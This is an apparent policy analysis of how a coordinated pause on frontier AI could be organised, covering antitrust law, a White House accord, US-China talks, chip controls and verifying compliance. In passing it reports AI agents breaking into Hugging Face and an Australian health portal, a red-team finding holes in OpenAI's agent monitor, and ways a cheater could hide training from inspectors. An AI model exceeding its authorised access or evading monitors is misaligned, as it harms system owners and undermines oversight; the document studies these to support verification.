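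An antitrust exemption would make a pause lawful but wouldn't require anyone to take part. It could also protect ordinary collusion if Congress wrote it too broadly. Felstead wants a narrow, conditional mechanism and opposes any general antitrust exemption for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

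The third remedy is to replace the agreement with a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. A company that stopped would then be obeying the law. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A legal duty is also the only one of these remedies that binds a company unwilling to pause. In the simplest version of the companies' dilemma, a company gains 2 points by racing instead of pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 point if its rival races. An expected fine of more than 2 points makes pausing the better choice in both cases. The expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a government that can detect only one violation in four needs a penalty of more than 8 points.

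### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The one-page Accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
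2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor. None of the Accord's four layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop, and none restricts using a model to build its successor. A company could satisfy all four while automating its capability research as fast as it likes.

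The Accord could still help prepare for a pause. The companies promised to meet and set common standards, which gives them a reason to talk regularly, and the president's approval to do so. Outside auditors would gain experience inside the companies. The text also includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the president's signature on a voluntary statement doesn't change the Sherman Act, so the companies could not safely use their meetings to agree on a slowdown.

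Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing", and he has rejected anything stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, that month, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders took opposite positions on the day they met in Shenzhen.

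A president who considers the danger a hoax is unlikely to order a pause because of a forecast. An accident might change his mind, as accidents changed the companies' behaviour in the summer. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the accident produced no law, only the Accord, a voluntary statement that came two months later.

### Rules for training and internal use

Lawmakers have mostly focused on what companies disclose and what they release. A pause on automated research would need rules about training and internal use.

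Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation, and a draft of the Great American AI Act was circulating. Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. A regulator would need the same resources to decide when a pause should start.

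Anthropic's proposals have moved steadily closer to a pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration because it can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent experts would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model's deployment.

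Under that plan, a company whose model failed the test on automated research might lose the right to sell it but could still use it to develop the next generation. Amodei's November outline closes this gap by letting regulators stop training runs and internal use as well. In the earlier essay, he had also written that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he advised against writing those measures too soon.

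The states of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier AI. Amodei supported all three and describes them as transparency laws. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Such laws could help a regulator notice that a company was nearing a trigger, but on Amodei's description they don't give anyone the power to stop the company.

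States could pass stricter laws unless Congress overrides them with a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025, supporters of preemption in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI but proposed no federal rules to replace state laws. More recent proposals would combine preemption with some federal regulation.

The practical argument for a single national rule is fairly strong. If California, New York and Illinois each set a different trigger for a pause, a company operating in all three would have to obey the strictest one, so a single state would in effect decide the pace of the whole country's AI industry. A foreign government would also find it hard to negotiate with a country whose limits varied by state. Altman has asked for a federal framework with consistent requirements.

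Amodei wants federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it already covers. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Liability gives a company a financial reason to stop when it sees a danger that no regulator has noticed.

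The worst outcome for a pause would be a weak federal law with broad preemption, because neither the federal government nor the states would then have the power to stop a company. A strong federal law could justify overriding the states, but only on when companies must stop, because a coordinated pause needs a common trigger. While nobody knows how strong the federal law will be, the case is stronger for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

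### The charge of digging a moat

Some of the strongest opponents of these measures see them as protection for the leading companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of forming a duopoly. He calls their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

Rules can favour large companies. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small developer's revenue. The leading companies know the most about frontier models, so a regulator will depend on them when it writes the standards. A pause also protects the leading companies from newcomers.

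The usual reply is that these rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up with a smaller model would be exempt. A limit on capability also restricts the leader first. If the leading company reached the limit eight months before its rival, it would have to wait and lose its lead. A company trying to protect a monopoly wouldn't normally choose a rule that lets its competitors catch up.

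That reply is convincing for a short pause but weaker for a long one. A newcomer with a better idea could never use that idea to overtake the four or five companies at the limit, which could share the market for years. Amodei's safeguards address abuse by the government instead. He would restrict its power to the four dangers and add protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

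Sacks's objection also applies much more to an exemption than to a legal duty. Under an exemption, the companies would write the terms and decide whom to invite. If Congress set the limit and an agency enforced it, the companies would have less control over who benefits. The administration has rejected the exemption, arguing in part that it would be a moat, but it has also resisted the regulation that would make an exemption unnecessary.

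### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began talking about AI risk again in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover ways to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. At their second meeting, in Washington in September, the leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met a third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' accounts of the September agreement differ mainly in wording, but the leaders' remarks about AI differed more.

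| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Attitude to AI development in September | Trump wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" | Xi wanted it "always under human control" |
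| Result of the November meeting | Humans must take part in any major military decision | The countries should work together on security risks and human control |

None of this slows AI development in either country. Trump also claimed in September that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In his public remarks, Xi neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim.

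Setting up the incident channel would take steps that a pause would also require. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would need technical staff to run the channel. A pause would need a different threshold, such as a model's ability to do research instead of the damage it has caused.

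Such a channel would be useful if an AI agent from one country got into the other's systems. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in 2026. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

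Progress has been slow, though. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that by the Shenzhen meeting the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but its scope and operation were still unclear. Before the meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

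The military agreement has a precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation on AI followed until 2026. Such promises are easy to make because neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, but a pause would require both to give up something they want.

### China's position

Chinese officials speak more warmly about AI safety than Trump does. After the May summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI". Xi told Trump in September that their countries, as leading AI nations, had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage the technology for good. In Shenzhen he repeated his call to keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans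 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

These statements support cooperation and human control but include no offer to slow Chinese development. Guo put development before governance. Xi also risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump is publicly refusing to slow down. Such remarks don't show whether Beijing would accept a pause if Washington proposed one. An American offer with specific limits would be a much better test.

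Chinese state media have been openly hostile to the companies' version. China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on standards before negotiating with China, and to increase the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he is asking China to stay behind.

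Chinese scholars are more interested in whether any agreement would last. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the United States and China must keep their relationship from "being held hostage by domestic politics". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks frequent summits are useful when they create institutions that can handle disputes without the two presidents stepping in each time. Trump, by contrast, emphasized the presidents' personal role when he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

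Sun's point is especially important for a pause because an agreement that depends on two men's friendship could end with an election, an illness or a quarrel about tariffs. If both countries had permanent offices that exchanged reports every week, officials could settle small disputes before either government decided to resume training. The incident channel would be a sensible place to start, because building it would not require either country to give up any capability.

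The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the summit, where they will probably have to settle import duties and the fate of the trade truce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### How large is the American lead?

The US government's willingness to pause depends partly on how far ahead it thinks the country is. Trump said in September that the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. Amodei at times put the lead at 6 to 12 months, and Scher and colleagues put it at about six months.

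Everyone who gives a figure for the US lead has a reason to prefer a high or a low one. Trump wants credit for winning. Amodei needs a lead large enough to make pacing feasible but small enough to justify stricter export controls. Scher and colleagues want a treaty, and a short lead supports their case because the United States could not gain enough time alone.

If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, the United States could easily stay ahead through the 60- to 90-day waiting periods that Amodei proposes, and probably through a joint pause of several months. If the lead is six months, a pause of that length by American companies alone could erase it. But Trump draws the opposite conclusion from his figure. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

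There is a case for negotiating from that position. Chan thinks Trump's confidence makes it easier for him to approve talks. The leading country can also offer its rival more, because a pause lowers the risk for both but only the leader gives up a chance to extend its advantage. But McGuire says China would be difficult to persuade because it is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a pause would require it to stop trying.

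### Chips as protection and as an obstacle

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. They make a pause safer for the United States, because a rival with fewer chips needs longer to catch up if it cheats or never joins. The most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier, according to AsiaOne. He believes China's own chips are probably many years behind.

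Chinese companies have found ways around the controls, mainly by renting chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying.

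On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting how Chinese companies rent advanced computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. Data centres that share work count as one. Five countries with a higher risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements.

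The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A frontier training run uses many thousands, so the rule would cover it. But the threshold is nearly 50 times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. On the assumptions used earlier for that treaty, 760 H100s would reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule would therefore help to contain a frontier competitor but couldn't enforce a strict worldwide stop.

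By a rough calculation, the rule might gain five to seven months. This assumes that China's total compute doubles every year, which is an illustration and not a forecast. Losing all its rented chips would then set China back about five months if they make up a quarter of the total, or about seven if they make up a third. The real effect would be smaller if companies found new routes or bought more H200s, but even half the estimated gain would exceed what Anthropic's 14-day rule is likely to achieve.

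Some members of Congress want tougher controls. The House has passed a bill on remote access. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licences, to track chips after sale and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Amodei supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz names as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Internationally, Amodei's plan is to hold talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

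Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the Commerce Department announced its rule. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, so the controls have not stopped talks. A pause is a much bigger request than a meeting, because China would have to stop near its present level while the United States kept more and better chips and could restart faster when the pause ended. From Beijing's point of view, such a deal might make a temporary disadvantage permanent.

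The controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop a domestic supply. If they succeed, the controls will give the United States less protection during a pause, and an offer of chips will be a weaker incentive for China to join one.

Washington could offer Beijing something in return for stopping, for example by allowing more chip sales to Chinese data centres that accept inspectors. These sales would leave China with more computing power if the agreement collapsed, so the United States would want to release the chips slowly and keep the right to stop deliveries. China would also be taking a risk, because it would be limiting its research in return for sales that the next US president could cancel.

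In May, Sun suggested holding talks about chip exports separately, to create a better atmosphere for discussing AI risks. That is good advice for setting up an incident channel, because two governments can report accidents to each other without agreeing on chip exports. It would be much harder to follow in negotiations over a pause, because the number of chips each country owns largely determines how much it would give up by pausing and how quickly it could break its promise.

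## Could cheating be detected?

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to establish that nobody was carrying out a large training run or using AI systems for capability research, and that there were no data centres they didn't know about. Large training runs are the easiest to rule out. Small experiments designed and run by AI agents are the hardest, and they are the kind of work that automation speeds up.

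Most proposals start with the chips, an approach that goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count, because algorithms and data take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses.

### How large is a violation?

A rough calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A project that lasts 90 days then needs

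chips = total operations / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare how data centres of different sizes look from outside, and the last column of the table draws on their comparison.

| Total operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
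| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kilowatts | Small chillers or ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning |

These figures are approximate. The largest run would need about 13,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the faster speed used earlier for the MIRI treaty. A cheater could instead spread the run over a year and use about 8,000 of the slower chips.

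Even so, the run in the top row would be hard to hide. With the same compute, a company could run a thousand experiments of the size in the bottom row, each testing a different idea for a better algorithm. A hidden cluster of 320 chips could finish one such experiment every nine days. How much the company would learn depends on whether small experiments predict what works at frontier scale, which Chan and colleagues treat as an open question. If they don't, secret research would need far more chips, and inspectors would be much more likely to find it.

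### Finding a secret site

Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, track it through testing, packaging and delivery to a known data centre, and later check random samples to confirm that the chips were still there. Production depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work with today's technology, because governments could stop production at these few plants if tracking failed.

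The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but the locations of far fewer are known. The large data centres that Epoch AI identified from public sources house only 15% of the worldwide total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search to trace many of the remaining chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. A cheater who gathered 3% of these missing chips in one place could carry out the 10²⁶ run in 90 days.

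Satellites can help to find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Cooling towers usually stand on much bigger buildings, so they look out of place on a compact data centre. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one in the sample. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

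Electricity records have a similar limit. They can help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike offices. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could visit all of them. But perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and an experiment with 32 chips would use less than 0.05. A steady load also doesn't prove that anyone is training AI, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. Inspectors could therefore use satellite images and power records to decide where to search, but they would still have to go inside.

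Detection is harder if the owner is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Hiding a site also takes more builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

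### Checking the known data centres

Inspectors can be certain that no training is happening at a known site if the chips are switched off. They can seal the equipment, watch it with tamper-proof cameras and measure its power use. Shutting down the chips this way would work now, but it would end every permitted use of them. Most designs for a pause let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors need a way to tell prohibited training from permitted computation.

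*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how cheating might be detected. Each company would confidentially declare which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for, including the code, data and resulting models. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that the rules allowed it, and that the chips had no time left for anything else. The researchers, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation, propose six layers of checks.

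| Layer | How it works | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip runs only approved software and signs a record of its work | No; attackers could probably get around current versions |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Only weaker versions; the best ones need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signs of activity | No; the methods for interpreting the readings are unfinished |
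| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for evidence, with or without permission | Yes |

The first layer would give the most precise information, because the chip would sign a record of the code and data it used. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

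Checking from outside the chip avoids that expense. To verify a declared training run, inspectors could have the company save its intermediate results. They would then choose segments at random, repeat them on chips they trusted, and compare the answers. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

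By this formula, inspectors need to check 59 segments for a 95% chance of detection if 5% of the run is false, and about 3,000 if only 0.1% is false. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise a false segment when they see one. A company might produce records that pass the check even though the training never happened as described, and researchers are still developing tests for that.

Repeating declared work also can't reveal work that nobody declared. To detect that, inspectors would use sensors to estimate the chips' total computing and subtract the declared amount. If the estimate were accurate to within 5% at a site with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips could escape notice. On the earlier assumptions, those chips would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations but only 14 hours for an experiment of 10²³. Sensors this accurate would therefore be good enough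 to stop a frontier training run but nearly useless against algorithmic research.

The sensors are at the laboratory stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current entering an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, served them and did other work. Some recordings include training sessions hidden inside work declared as serving customers, a deception inspectors would face. The method would still have to work on thousands of chips, in a building run by someone trying to defeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging everything that enters and leaves a cluster to give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips have done, but it doesn't try to find undeclared chips.

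Several imperfect layers can together give a good chance of detection. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and all were independent, their combined chance would be 88%. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on somebody talking, so a project run by a few loyal people might evade all three. The three technical layers would then have a combined chance of 66%, and unlike the other three, they aren't ready. A cheater will also look for the weakest point, so even perfect monitoring of every known data centre would be little help if the violation took place in an unknown one.

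### Telling research from everything else

Like small experiments, the design work in capability research is hard to detect. When an AI agent designs a training method, the chips are running a finished model, just as they do when an agent repairs a customer's website. Power readings may help to distinguish training a model from running one, but they can't show what the model is working on. The exemption for safety research makes detection harder, because permitted and forbidden projects can use the same models, code and chips.

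Inspectors would therefore have to look at what the agents wrote and did. A program on a secure computer could in principle search those records for forbidden research and report only the suspicious cases. The number of flagged cases would be a problem, since Anthropic's monitors already flag far more transcripts than its staff read. Inspectors would also have to trust the company to hand over all the records, or install loggers it couldn't bypass.

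Rules that don't depend on a project's purpose are easier to check. If a company's staff may use a new model only for testing, any research job that calls the model is a violation. Amodei's proposed waiting period exempts safety work, so someone would have to judge whether each job qualifies.

Whistleblowers can recognise a project's purpose, and companies could set up programmes for them quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see parts of what their employer has declared, so that they can notice false statements. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and perhaps pay rewards. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then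 94% if 287 people know and 10% if ten people know.

With automation, a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few executives, some trusted researchers and the staff who maintain the machines. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could require companies to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

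Finding a violation late may be almost as bad as missing it. In the earlier illustration, where AI does 80% of capability research, inspectors had about 25 days before a cheater gained three months of progress at the old pace, so occasional audits would be much too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that the time left to respond shrinks as a pause goes on.

### Inspectors who stay

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Governments have used the approach in other industries. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises large banks from within, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants.

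Anthropic began to carry out his promise a month after he made it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with alignment colleagues.

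Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- **Narrow reviews:** evaluators investigate a specific question and need the company's approval to publish.
- **Wider information:** evaluators see more and may publish without approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions.
- **Employee-like access:** evaluators work inside the company, with similar rights to publish.

METR is at the third level. Anthropic cannot veto its findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

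This is a lot of access for a company to grant voluntarily, but METR uses it to assess risk, and policing a pause would require more. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Capability researchers try to improve the architecture, among other things, so evaluators who can't see it could miss an important advance. Evaluators would also need complete records of how the company used its chips. The check on Anthropic's compute for safety work, which was planned but left out of METR's assessment, would be essential during a pause.

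Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision, because a large bank gets teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

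OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI says the arrangement meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than that pledge.

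Limited access can still produce useful results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector who planned to rely on a company's monitoring records would want to know about such weaknesses before a pause began.

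Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators, but each company chooses its own. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. American companies could share an auditor, as *Coordinated Pausing* describes. A pause with China would need inspectors whom both governments accepted, because Beijing is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit chosen by the company under inspection.

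### What inspection would give away

An inspector who could examine a company's models, code and data could also steal them, and a stolen model might be worth more to a rival than the pause. Baker and colleagues propose a secure computing cluster that both sides help control. The inspectors supply and guard the chips so the company can't tamper with the tests. The company controls the room and everything that leaves it, so the inspectors get only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

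Short answers protect the model well. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 billion bytes at one byte per parameter. A few bits could still reveal a valuable fact about how the model works, so the company would want to approve the questions. But if it knows the questions in advance, it can prepare its model to pass. The company and the inspectors would have to agree on the kinds of test, while the inspectors kept the exact questions secret.

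Some chips can perform a similar exchange themselves, using a feature called Confidential Computing. Each party encrypts its information, and only a program that everyone has examined can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot shows that this can work between willing parties, but rival states would also need hardware that a determined government couldn't break into.

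A related fear is that monitoring devices could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. The two sides could choose a simple public design together, keep the devices off the internet and take random samples apart. They might have to install millions of devices. This is possible, but it would take much longer than the few weeks' warning a pause might get, so governments would need to start before agreeing to a pause.

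Military secrecy may be harder to work around than trade secrets. A government might let inspectors into a commercial data centre but refuse to show them what its armed forces compute. But there are some precedents for openness. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and arms inspectors have worked with escorts for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such legal and political obstacles out of their analysis and warn that these obstacles may matter before the technical limits do.

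If military sites were exempt, they would be the obvious place for a secret project. A compromise might let inspectors count the chips and measure the power use without seeing the work. On the earlier assumptions, an exempt site limited to 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could finish an experiment of 10²³ operations every three days.

The parties would also have to decide how to respond to a refusal or a suspicious reading. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate has something serious to hide. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for an explanation, then an investigation, closer monitoring, and a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster. Without such steps, the other side would have to choose between ignoring a strange power reading and abandoning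 the agreement.

Inspectors' powers could be abused. A government might use them to favour one company or to watch its critics, and a remote switch meant for forbidden chips could disable a rival's whole industry. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of the switch. They would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities, small companies and individuals.

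That limit would leave most small-scale algorithmic research unchecked. To find experiments on 32 chips, inspectors would need to search ordinary buildings and read the AI records of ordinary businesses, and would probably still miss many. It would be more realistic to police large training runs strictly and accept that some research will continue in secret. Cheaters would then have better algorithms when training resumed.

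## How long could a pause last, and how would it end?

Even if nobody cheats, a company may be able to advance much faster after a pause than before it. During the pause, factories keep making chips, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and rivals outside the agreement keep catching up. Investors who have paid for new data centres will want to use them for more than serving old models, and each month of waiting costs more as the number of chips grows.

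### The jump when training resumes

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Suppose the compute available to a company grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. After a two-year pause, the company has about 56 times the effective compute it started with, since (2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56. If algorithms don't improve during the pause, it has about 6 times as much as it started with, since 2.5² ≈ 6.

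| Length of pause | Chips and algorithms both improve | Only chips | Only algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 times | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 56 times | 6 times | 9 times |
| 5 years | 24,000 times | 98 times | 243 times |

Without a pause, effective compute would have grown just as much, but companies would have spread that growth over several models and could have tested each one before training the next. After a pause, they could skip the intermediate models.

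The growth rates are illustrative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would make the two-year jump 100-fold. Estimates of the growth from algorithmic progress alone vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 9 times a year for the most efficient models, with a range of 3 to 40.

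Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore overlook methods that help only at scale. Much of the historical gain also came from a single change of architecture, so a pause might produce no important discovery, or one that brings larger gains than the table assumes.

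A jump in compute could also speed up recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, the sixfold growth in chips alone would shorten a year-long explosion to a little over three months. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's scenario for a long US–China agreement, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The same explosion would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

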